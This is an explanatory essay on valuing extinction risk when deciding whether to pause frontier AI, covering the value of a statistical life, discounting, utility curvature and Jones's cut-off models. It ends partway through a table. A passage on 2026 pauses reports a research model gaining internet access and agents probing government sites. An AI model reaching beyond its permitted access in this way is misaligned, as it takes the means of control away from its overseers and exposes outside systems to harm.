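# The Value of Life and Discounting in Decisions to Pause Frontier AI

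## What a pause trades away, and the ideas needed to value it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Since about 2023, a small group of economists has treated the choice between developing the next systems and pausing as a problem in valuing risks to life, using the tools that governments apply to road safety, medicine and climate policy. Going ahead may bring much faster growth and longer lives, but it also carries some chance that the technology kills everyone. Pausing delays these gains, and people who die in the meantime miss them, but it may reduce the danger if researchers use the time to make the systems safer. The economists ask how large a chance of extinction the gains could justify, and how long a pause a given reduction in that risk could justify.

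In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, which would multiply consumption per person about 55 times over forty years. US income per person only doubled over the past forty years, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of Jones's work from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could also cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Jones argues that the benefits and dangers probably come together, since the AI most able to transform the economy is also the most likely to threaten people's survival. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a pause would give up little and offer little protection.

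### Pauses and pacing in 2026

A pause here means a deliberate delay in training or deploying more capable AI, lasting anywhere from months to forever. Companies' own pauses have so far been shorter. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the company's second halt in three months. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment (how well it pursues the goals its developers intend).

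The proposals go further. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and its plan includes a temporary pause that the United States and China would observe together. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers": in his view people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth. For the United States alone, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) lists four options:

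- a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, for instance by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (say 70 percent) and for published safety research (say 25 percent), which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to automate their AI research;
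- a cap on the risk that each company may create, for example 1 percent a month, with outside assessors to judge it.

In his September essay, Amodei proposes slowing gains in capability rather than stopping them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but still argued for a slowdown. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to help build the means to slow down if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reasonably objects that the word "pacing" is vague and could cover many different measures. The economics depends less on the label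 than on how long the benefits are delayed and how far the danger falls in the meantime.

### How large the danger is

Extinction risk enters the models in two forms. A one-time risk, δ, is the probability that adopting the technology kills everyone, faced once. A yearly hazard, h, is the chance of extinction in each year that the technology is in use or the danger lasts. At 1 percent a year for 40 years, the chance of getting through is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, about 0.67, which leaves a 33 percent chance of extinction. Simple addition would give 40 percent, but it counts disasters in later years that an earlier disaster has already ruled out. For a hazard that runs continuously over T years the formula is

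δ = 1 − e^(−hT),

and with h = 0.01 and T = 40 it again gives 33 percent. (Jones's paper has δ for the yearly rate, so a reader who goes to the original should watch for the switch.)

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. They answered before AI systems could work for long stretches on their own, so the survey is best read as a record of what researchers thought at the time.

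Some figures from 2026 are far higher. To illustrate a risk cap, the AI Futures Project assumes a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed from the full automation of coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, a dangerous stretch of about a year and a half. With the group's safety rules in force, the assumed chance falls to around 40 percent. The group says it is highly uncertain and gives these numbers as examples. Gan (2026) still adopts the 75 percent figure for full-speed risk in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of such rules.

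The formula makes these figures comparable. The conversions in the table are simple arithmetic on the published numbers, except for the 33 percent, which is Jones's own figure.

| Assumption | Period | Yearly hazard, h | Total risk, δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, lower case: 1% a year | 40 years | 0.01 | 33% |
| AI Futures Project, full speed | 1.5 years | 0.92 | 75% |
| AI Futures Project, three companies at 1% a month each | about 17 months, the time it takes to reach 40% | 0.36 | 40% |

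The totals differ by a factor of about two, and the yearly rates by a factor of about ninety. Someone who hears only "1 percent" needs to know whether it is the risk per year, per month or in total.

None of these numbers is a measured frequency, because there are no past cases to count. Jones wrote that his own rates, 1 and 2 percent a year, are "completely made up", and he chose them to show how the trade-off works. The numbers also cover different outcomes. In the models, the bad outcome is everyone's death, whereas the survey and the AI Futures Project include a permanent loss of control that some or all people might survive. Using 75 percent in an extinction model therefore assumes that takeover is as bad as everyone's death.

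Amodei instead rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the probability depends on how carefully people build the systems. This is a good objection to a calculation that takes δ as given and considers only whether to build AI. It has less force against a calculation about a pause, where the whole benefit of waiting comes from lowering δ. But it does mean that the size of the risk today cannot settle whether to pause. The decision depends on how much a delay would lower the risk, and there is even less evidence about that.

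### Growth and survival on one scale

Economists use expected utility to weigh a richer life against a risk of death. They score how good each outcome is, multiply each score by the outcome's probability, and add the results. In an invented example, everyone consumes $40,000 a year, roughly the US average, and a year of such a life scores 6 points, a figure Jones gets from studies of what people pay for safety. One point is what another $40,000 would add if every extra dollar were worth as much as the next dollar is today. Being dead scores 0. A new technology will kill everyone with probability δ and otherwise permanently raise consumption tenfold, to $400,000.

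If every extra dollar added the same value, the nine extra portions of $40,000 would add nine points, and a year of life after success would score 15. Going ahead would then have an expected score of (1 − δ) × 15, compared with a certain 6 for leaving the technology alone. The two are equal at δ = 60 percent. This is the risk cut-off, δ*, the highest one-time extinction risk at which going ahead scores at least as well as leaving the technology alone.

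But an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Under logarithmic utility, a common textbook choice, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, here 0.69 points. The first extra $40,000 is one doubling, while the ninth, which raises consumption from $360,000 to $400,000, adds only 0.11 points. All nine together add 2.3 points instead of 9, so a year of life after success scores 8.3 and the cut-off drops from 60 percent to 28. The technology is the same in both calculations, so the drop comes entirely from the assumption about what extra money is worth to people who already have a lot of it. If that value falls faster than under logarithmic utility, the cut-off is lower still.

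Discounting gives less weight to what comes later. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it is in the future. A year of welfare a century from now counts for 37 percent of a year today if ρ is 1 percent, and 14 percent if ρ is 2 percent. An endless run of equally good years is worth 1/ρ of those years, which is 100 years at 1 percent and 50 at 2 percent, so doubling ρ halves the loss from extinction.

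It also halves the value of permanent riches, which is why ρ has no effect on the tenfold gamble. Both options last forever, so the rate shrinks them equally and cancels out, as in Jones's simplest model. A pause is different because its losses come during the years of waiting, while the lower chance of extinction protects all the years after. A higher ρ therefore tends to make a pause look worse. Discounting dollars is a separate matter. Even when ρ is zero, an extra dollar counts for less in a richer future because the people who receive it need it less.

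These models leave the choice to a social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who maximises total expected welfare. This assumption matters most because it determines whose deaths count. In a world of eight billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, of which a company with 5,000 employees would expect 50 to be its own. The company can collect a good part of the profits but bears almost none of the expected deaths, so it will accept more risk than the planner would. Jones also worries about temperament, and told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Modellers still have to decide whether the planner counts only people now alive or also those not yet born.

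Unlike real governments, a planner also has no rivals. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and the welfare calculation can help assess only the second claim. It can show that a pause everybody complied with would be worth having, but not whether anyone could bring one about.

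### Where the method comes from

The approach has two roots, one in health economics and one in the study of catastrophes. In health economics, Sherwin Rosen worked out in 1988 what a longer life is worth to someone who also values consumption. Jones credits him with the remark that a year of life can hardly be worth less than that year's consumption, since a person has to be alive to consume anything. Robert Hall and Jones (2007) applied the idea to growing economies. As people get richer, extra goods add less and less to a year of life while an extra year keeps its worth, so people spend a rising share of their income on health. Jones (2016) applied this to dangerous technologies and argued that a rich society may do best to slow its growth or steer research towards saving lives. In the study of catastrophes, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued in *Catastrophe* (2004)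 for applying cost-benefit analysis to disasters that could end the human race. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner added extinction to Jones's 2016 framework, with a risk that rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Jones then applied the approach to AI in a paper circulated in 2023 and published in 2024, where the tolerable chance of extinction ranges from one in three to almost zero, depending on the assumptions. He warns that the results are neither predictions nor policy prescriptions. He had no record of extinctions to work from, and he tied the model to observed behaviour through the price that ordinary Americans put on small cuts in their own risk of death.

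## From the value of a statistical life to the price of extinction risk

Economists call this price the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and that each would pay $1,000 to remove it. On average one of them would have died, and together they would pay $10 million to prevent that death. The VSL is the payment divided by the cut in risk:

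VSL = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million.

Each person in the example paid for a small reduction in risk without knowing who would otherwise have died. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns that the resulting value of a statistical life does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Extinction risk from AI falls between a small private risk and certain death, since it may be several percent and threatens everyone at once. Much therefore depends on how well a value estimated from small private risks applies to a larger, shared one.

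### How economists measure it

Much of the evidence on the VSL comes from wages. If two jobs need the same skills, but one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death and pays $1,000 more, workers who take the riskier job imply a VSL of $10 million by their choice. Researchers look for such premiums in wage data, after allowing for other things that affect pay. However, workers may misjudge the danger, and those who choose risky work may mind it less than most people do. Other studies use what people spend on safer cars or bicycle helmets. Surveys ask people what they would pay for a given cut in risk. They can cover any risk, but respondents don't have to spend the money.

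Estimates of the VSL vary widely. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, cite a study of airbags and used-car prices that estimated $9 million to $11 million, and a study of re-enlistment bonuses for US soldiers that estimated only $3 million to $4 million. They report that most estimates lie between 3 and 10 times lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, note that a 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development covered 277 studies from 49 countries.

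### What US agencies use

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, current version effective March 2026) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure with prices and real incomes. The $10 million that economists use for AI is therefore a round number on the low side of current practice.

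The Consumer Product Safety Commission has gone back to a single VSL for all ages. Its 2024 guidance had called for a second calculation using $26 million for children, twice the adult figure. The commission withdrew that guidance on 24 February (Federal Register, 2026), partly because the evidence for doubling came from only four surveys. An executive order of February 2025 had also brought the commission under the same White House guidance as other agencies. The commission's notice includes a median US estimate of about $7 million, but this comes from a 2003 review, so the transport department's number reflects more than two additional decades of inflation and income growth.

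EPA made a larger change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), a January document on gas turbines, when it stopped giving a dollar value to the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It said it would resume once it was confident enough in its modelling. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA had reported the uncertainty in these benefits for decades, and that the new analysis has only six lines on the uncertainty in costs. Hubbell has a stake in the matter because he led the team that developed EPA's software for estimating benefits. But the two economists are right that a comparison that counts the costs in dollars and leaves out the deaths will favour weak rules. The same would happen with AI if a government counted the growth lost to a pause but left out the extinction risk because nobody can measure it well.

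### From dollars to years of consumption

To use the VSL in a growth model, economists have to express it in the same units as consumption. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, divides a VSL of $10 million by US consumption per person in 2023, about $56,000, and finds that the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of average consumption.

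In *The A.I. Dilemma* he values a single year. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, and $10 million spread over 40 years is $250,000 a year. With consumption at about $40,000 a year, each year of life is worth 6.25 times what the person consumes in it, which Jones rounds to 6. This is v(c), the value of a year of life:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c) ≈ 6.

Here u(c) is the utility of a year with consumption c, and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. The denominator values every dollar of consumption at the utility of the last dollar. The numerator includes the much greater value of the first dollars, which pay for food and shelter, so a year of life can be worth six times what a person spends in it.

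The two conversions do not quite agree, since 180 years of consumption spread over 40 years of life gives a v of 4.5. The later paper uses a higher figure for consumption but the same $10 million VSL. Pairing the $56,000 consumption figure with the transport department's VSL for the same year, $13.2 million, gives 5.9, so 6 is still a reasonable value for v. This value assumes people care equally about all their remaining years. If they discount later years at 2 percent, 40 years count as only about 27.5, and the same $10 million implies a v of about 9.

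### The price of a 1 percent risk

An extinction risk of 1 percent exposes each person to a 1 percent risk of death. At $10 million per life, removing that risk would be worth $100,000 per person, while US GDP is only about $85,000 per person. By Jones's reckoning, then, removing the risk would be worth more than the country produces in a year.

The $100,000 is more affordable than it sounds because it buys safety for the rest of a person's life. Spread over 40 years, it comes to $2,500 a year, about 6 percent of annual consumption of $40,000. Multiplying the one-time extinction risk by the value of a year of life, δ × v = 0.01 × 6, also gives 6 percent of consumption every year. Jones suggests a shorter schedule of 5 to 10 percent of income a year if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years. These figures measure only what safety is worth and leave open how much of it the money can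 buy.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* also arrives at a figure close to 1 percent, for a wider set of dangers. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. The paper defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and it assumes a population of up to 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Constant risk is a weak assumption for AI, as Shulman and Thornley partly concede, but their argument does not need a precise figure. They argue that, by ordinary cost-benefit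 analysis, governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing.

### When the risk is large

Simple multiplication fails as the risk grows. At δ = 50 percent, it implies that people would give up 300 percent of their consumption, which is impossible. The exact answer depends on how much worse off people become as their consumption falls, so calculating it requires a utility function.

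Take today's consumption as 1 and assume that it would otherwise stay constant. With curvature γ = 2, utility is u(c) = ū − 1/c, where ū is a constant. Jones sets ū at 7, so that a year of life today scores 6, in line with v = 6, and being dead scores 0. People who keep the risk have an expected score of 6(1 − δ). People who remove it by giving up a share x of their consumption for good have a certain score of 7 − 1/(1 − x). The largest sacrifice worth making is the one that leaves the two equal:

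7 − 1/(1 − x) = 6(1 − δ), which gives x = 6δ / (1 + 6δ).

For a small δ, the denominator is close to 1, so the formula almost reduces to multiplying by 6. The table gives the arithmetic for larger risks.

| One-time extinction risk removed, δ | Simple multiplication, 6δ | Exact sacrifice, x | Exact sacrifice out of $40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | $24 |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | $2,264 |
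| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | $15,000 |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | $30,000 |
| 100% | 600% | 86% | $34,286 |

The top row shows the 1-in-10,000 risk again. Paying $24 a year for 40 years comes to $960, which is close to the original $1,000 and differs only because v was rounded down to 6. The shortcut is still good enough for most purposes at a 1 percent risk, but at 10 percent it overstates the sacrifice by more than half.

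Martin and Pindyck derive a general version for any curvature above 1. In the notation used here it is

x = 1 − [1 + (γ − 1)vδ]^(−1/(γ − 1)),

and with γ = 2 and v = 6 it reduces to the formula above. For a 1 percent risk the choice of curvature hardly matters: x is 5.8 percent with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and 5.5 percent with γ = 3. For a 50 percent risk it is 95 percent in the first case and 62 percent in the second. So the price of a small extinction risk rests mainly on observed behaviour, while the price of a large one rests on the shape of a curve far from anything that wage studies have measured. Martin and Pindyck defend their own use of the VSL on the ground that even a severe pandemic is a small risk for each individual. That defence covers a 1 percent risk from AI, but hardly the 75 percent that the AI Futures Project assumes for a full-speed race.

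Hugonnier and colleagues, whose work Martin and Pindyck cite, used data on the health and medical spending of about 8,000 people to estimate a VSL of $8.4 million. They estimated that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death. In the bottom row of the table, avoiding certain death is worth $34,286 a year, or about $1.4 million over 40 years, against a VSL of $9.6 million. This gap is proportionally smaller, but both gaps arise because people can pay only out of what they have.

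The payment people would require to accept a risk has no such limit, and the choice about AI is closer to this case. With the same utility function, people would need a permanent 6.5 percent rise in consumption to accept a 1 percent risk of extinction, close to the 6 percent that simple multiplication gives. To accept a 10 percent risk, they would need their consumption to triple, whereas multiplication gives a rise of 60 percent. Simple multiplication therefore badly understates the compensation people would need to accept a large risk, even though it overstates what they would pay to avoid one. Critics who notice only the overstatement will wrongly conclude that VSL arithmetic gives extinction risk too much weight in a decision to go ahead with AI.

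### Wide estimates and limited wealth

The studies disagree so much that any single VSL is open to question. If v can be anything from 3 to 10, the exact sacrifice for removing a 1 percent risk runs from 2.9 to 9.1 percent of consumption. Even the low end is more than $1,100 a year for someone who consumes $40,000. The size of the risk matters more. With v at 6, moving from a 1 percent risk to a 10 percent risk raises the sacrifice from 5.7 to 37.5 percent, so better knowledge of the risk would help more than better wage studies.

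A stronger objection is that wealth is limited. Martin and Pindyck value the lives of all Americans at about $3,000 trillion using the usual VSL. The present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years is only about $800 trillion. Martin and Pindyck conclude that adding up individual VSLs overstates what society would pay when many lives are at stake.

This rules out the multiplication but not the exact calculation. No sacrifice in the table exceeds 86 percent of consumption, however large the risk, because life on the remaining 14 percent has no higher utility than death. Martin and Pindyck also use the VSL only to set how bad one death is, and use the utility function to determine how much people would give up.

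### A death that everyone shares

A 1 percent chance that everyone dies poses the same risk to each person as the certain death of a randomly chosen 1 percent of people, and VSL arithmetic gives both the same price. Many people would think the chance of extinction much worse. Workers who take a dangerous job can expect their families to live on and inherit what they own. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the property of the dead also passes to others, and the survivors consume as much as before. Extinction leaves no heirs or survivors, and the people who might have lived later are lost as well.

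This suggests that a VSL taken from private risks is too low for extinction, so it gives little support to the view that $100,000 is too much. Jones relies on this, as do Shulman and Thornley. They count only the deaths of people now alive and argue that the case for spending more is already strong on that basis.

The United States appears to have given up less to avoid deaths from Covid-19 than the value of a statistical life would imply. It gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, against a death rate of around 0.3 percent. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of death is worth $30,000 a person, or 35 percent of GDP per head, about nine times as much. The comparison is rough, because the victims were mostly old and the 4 percent is what people happened to lose, which may be well below the most they would have accepted. Jones sees little reason to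 think that 4 percent was the right amount. In 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that avoiding a pandemic with a 0.44 percent death rate would be worth 28 percent of GDP. Still, Covid shows that willingness to pay inferred from wages does not reliably predict what a country will spend.

### Several catastrophes at once

In a 2021 paper in *The Economic Journal*, Martin and Pindyck put disasters that kill people on the same scale as disasters that make them poorer. They treat a death as equal to a large fall in that person's consumption and use the VSL to set the size of the fall. With γ = 2 and a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption, a pandemic that kills 5 percent of the population is as bad as a 26 percent cut in everyone's consumption.

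They then model pandemics and economic crashes as random events. In their milder case, a pandemic comes once in 50 years on average and kills about 4 percent of the population, roughly the US toll of the 1918 influenza. People would permanently give up about 10 percent of consumption to eliminate that threat. In a harsher case, where pandemics come twice as often and economic crashes are smaller but much more frequent, they would give up 18 percent. Cutting the VSL from seven times lifetime consumption to three roughly halves these figures. The risk of economic crashes accounts for 35 to 40 percent of the willingness to pay, even though crashes and pandemics are independent.

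*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) illustrates the connection with a simpler example. Two disasters are certain to happen later unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. With γ = 2 and no discounting, people would give up 33 percent of consumption, now and later, to prevent one disaster if it were the only threat. If the other disaster were still going to happen, they would give up 40 percent, because they expect to be poorer and so the consumption they would save matters more to them. But they would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, well short of 80 percent, because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful.

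If preventing each disaster costs 35 percent of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, because 40 is more than 35. Yet society does best by preventing exactly one. Total welfare is then −4.62, compared with −4.73 if it prevents both and −5 if it prevents neither. (Utility is negative because the function has no added constant, and only the ranking matters.) Starting with the worst threat and working down the list can also miss the best plan. In another of their examples, with three catastrophes, it is best to prevent only the second and third, although the first would be the right choice if society could prevent only one.

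The same thing can happen with extinction. Suppose AI and an engineered pandemic are independent dangers, each with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Under the utility function with γ = 2 and v = 6, removing either danger is worth 37.5 percent of consumption, but removing both is worth only 53 percent. If each removal costs 30 percent of remaining consumption, removing only one danger gives the highest expected utility, at 5.01, compared with 4.96 for removing both and 4.86 for doing nothing. Unlike with the crashes, the second danger does not make removing the first worth more, because it leaves the survivors no poorer.

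None of this matters much for cheap measures. Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary cost-benefit rule for a small number of projects that are small relative to the economy, and a pause that cost 1 percent of consumption would probably qualify. The rule would not cover a pause that gave up years of explosive growth, and the value of such a pause would depend on how much society was already spending on other ways to stay alive.

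## How fast extra consumption loses its value

The value of 6 for v holds only at today's consumption, and the case for dangerous AI depends on people consuming far more. Economists therefore have to assume how the value of life changes as people grow richer. In Jones's two models of AI, changing this assumption alone lowers the tolerable chance of extinction from about one in three to one in fifty.

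### How long to run a dangerous technology

In the first model, society can run AI for T years and then switch it off for good. Consumption grows at rate g while AI runs, and each year carries an extinction hazard h. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so survivors enjoy the higher consumption, c₀e^(gT), from the first day. With a population of N and pure time preference ρ, expected welfare is

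EU = e^(−hT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first factor is the chance of survival. Running AI a little longer raises the utility of every future year at the rate g × u′(c)c, but it puts the whole of that utility at risk, which costs h × u(c). Continuing pays as long as the gain exceeds the cost. Dividing both by u′(c)c gives the point at which to stop:

v(c) = g/h.

Population and time preference both cancel out. With g at 10 percent and h at 1 percent, another year of AI makes people permanently 10 percent richer but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. At v = 6, that risk is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, so running AI is worthwhile. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and when v reaches 10, the loss from the risk equals the gain.

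How soon that happens depends on the utility function. Jones uses a standard family, known as constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Without the constant ū, utility would be negative at every level of consumption when γ is above 1, and everyone would be better off dead. With today's consumption as 1 and ū set to make v equal 6 today, the value of a year of life is:

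- 6 + log c when γ = 1
- 7c − 1 when γ = 2
- 6.5c² − 0.5 when γ = 3.

The differences come from u′(c)c, the denominator of v. Suppose consumption doubles. With γ = 1, the last dollar is worth half as much, so u′(c)c stays the same and v rises only as fast as utility. With γ = 2, the last dollar is worth a quarter as much, so u′(c)c halves and v roughly doubles. With γ = 3, the last dollar is worth an eighth as much, and v roughly quadruples.

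Jones's results for 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly hazard are as follows.

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total extinction risk, δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In every row, v rises from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility, the log of consumption must rise by 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. US income per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7, so people stop when they are 57 percent richer.

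With 10 percent growth and a hazard of 2 percent a year, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not start AI at all. This holds whatever γ is, because curvature matters only once consumption has changed, and without AI it never does. At the same growth rate, society should not start AI if the hazard is above 10/6, or about 1.67 percent a year.

The fall from 40 years to none is steep but continuous. With logarithmic utility and 10 percent growth, the formula rearranges to T = 1/h − 60, which gives 40 years at a hazard of 1 percent, 20 years at 1.25 percent and just under 7 at 1.5 percent. Nobody knows the hazard from advanced AI to within half a percentage point, so the logarithmic version of the model gives very little practical guidance about when to stop.

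It also has an odd feature. If engineers halve the hazard to 0.5 percent, the best run lengthens to 140 years and the total risk rises from 33 to 50 percent. As the hazard shrinks towards zero, the total risk that the model accepts climbs towards 63 percent, because society uses up the extra safety by running AI for longer. With γ = 2 the total never exceeds 5.4 percent, for any combination of growth and hazard, and with γ = 3 it never exceeds 2.9 percent. (These are calculations from Jones's formulas, not figures from his paper.)

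The model makes AI look better than it should by assuming that growth stops when AI does, which leaves the planner to choose between AI and stagnation. Houlden, in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024), lets the economy grow at 2 percent without AI and spreads the danger over time. In a case with almost logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15, because a society that will get richer anyway gains less from each year of AI and loses more if it dies out. With γ at 2 or 3, the optimal time is already so short that the change makes little difference, except where it leads the planner never to start AI.

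### A single gamble and the ceiling on utility

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the start. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption carries a one-time extinction risk δ, and if people survive, consumption grows at 10 percent a year instead of 2. The planner compares the welfare of the two futures, U, and goes ahead if the risk is below the cut-off

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

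Future welfare counts for less at the effective discount rate, D, which is pure time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones sets it at 2 percent. For γ above 1, and with today's consumption again equal to 1, welfare per person alive today is

U = ū/D − 1/[(γ − 1)(D + (γ − 1)g)].

When γ is above 1, a year's utility can approach ū but never pass it, however much people consume. The first term of the formula is what the future would be worth if everyone's utility were ū from the start. The second term is the shortfall that arises because utility starts below ū and rises towards it.

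With γ = 2 the ceiling is 7, and the first term is 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall is 25 at 2 percent growth and 8.3 at 10 percent, so the two futures are worth 325 and 341.7. AI raises welfare by only 5 percent, and the cut-off is 4.9 percent. Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once. This removes the shortfall, but welfare rises only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1 percent.

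| γ | Ceiling on a year's utility (today = 6) | δ* with 10% growth | δ* with infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

All of this assumes that AI doesn't change death rates. If AI also halved death rates, the cut-offs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 would rise above 25 percent.

The ceiling on utility explains the low figures in the bottom two rows. With γ = 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum possible utility in a year, so even infinite wealth can add only the remaining seventh. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain without AI, after discounting for the wait, so AI adds the other half, or 7.1 percent of the maximum. With γ = 3, the remaining gap is one-thirteenth, and ordinary growth closes two-thirds of it.

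Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity" because everyone would become as rich as Bill Gates. This is a fair approximation with γ = 2, where 10 percent growth captures two-thirds of the gain from infinite consumption, but with γ = 1.01 it captures about 4 percent.

Jones says that the tolerable risk depends critically on whether utility has a ceiling, but a ceiling makes the planner cautious only if present utility is close to it. In the top row of his table, where γ = 1.01, the ceiling is so far above present utility that the planner would accept a 93 percent chance of extinction for infinite consumption. At γ = 1 or below there is no ceiling, and the planner would take any risk short of certain death for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. That is a good reason to distrust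 a γ of 1 in this setting, but it does not show that 2 is the right value.

Changing the VSL, even over a wide range, moves the cut-off much less than raising γ from 1 to 2. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the cut-off is 8.7 percent when v is 3, 4.9 percent when v is 6, and 3.1 percent when v is 10.

These cut-offs come from the November 2023 working paper. In his 2025 summary of the published article, Jones gives the same 33 percent for logarithmic utility but "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, below the working paper's 4.9 percent. The second model seems to have changed between drafts, since Houlden summarises a version in which society discounts later generations' welfare at a different rate from the one individuals apply to their own lives. In every version, the cut-off falls steeply between γ = 1 and γ = 2.

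### What people's choices suggest about γ

Most estimates of γ lie in or near the range from 1 to 2, and the answer changes a lot within that range. Economists infer γ from several kinds of behaviour.

Estimates of γ based on working hours are the lowest. When wages rise by 1 percent, an hour of work buys 1 percent more goods, but the worker, now richer, values each of those goods γ percent less. If γ were far above 1, people would respond to higher wages by working much less. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, applied this reasoning to 33 sets of estimates and found an average γ of 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. The average rises to 0.97 under the most generous assumption about how much more people need to consume when working. For γ to exceed 2, higher wages would have to cut working hours more sharply than any of the studies found.

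Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, compare several other methods:

- Income tax gives about 1.5, on the assumption that governments set tax rates so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility.
- Saving gives 1.6, from the way consumption growth responded to interest rates between 1970 and 2011.
- Insurance gives 2.2, from how much cover people buy when premiums exceed expected claims.
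- Surveys of life satisfaction give 1.3, from how quickly the benefit of extra income fades.

Another method, based on the demand for food, gives 3.6, but its margin of error is so large that the estimate is almost useless. Groom and Maddison pool all the estimates and get 1.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. That interval is narrower than the evidence justifies. Pooling gives more weight to more precise estimates, and one of the income-tax estimates gets about 85 percent of the weight (by a calculation from the published standard errors). That estimate is precise because tax schedules fit a formula closely, and it relies on the doubtful assumption that politicians aim for equal sacrifice. Without that estimate, though, the pooled figure rises only to 1.6, with a wider interval of 1.4 to 1.8.

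Experts tend to give slightly lower values. Groom and Maddison cite a survey of more than 200 specialists in discounting, whose answers had a mean of 1.3 and a median of 1. The UK Treasury's guidance used 1, while advisers to the French government recommended 2.

Jones did not calculate cut-offs for most of these values, but they follow directly from his second model. The table uses his other assumptions, including v = 6 and unchanged death rates.

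| Evidence | γ | δ* with 10% growth | δ* with infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work (Chetty's higher average) | 0.97 | 41% | 100% |
| Experts, median | 1 | 36% | 100% |
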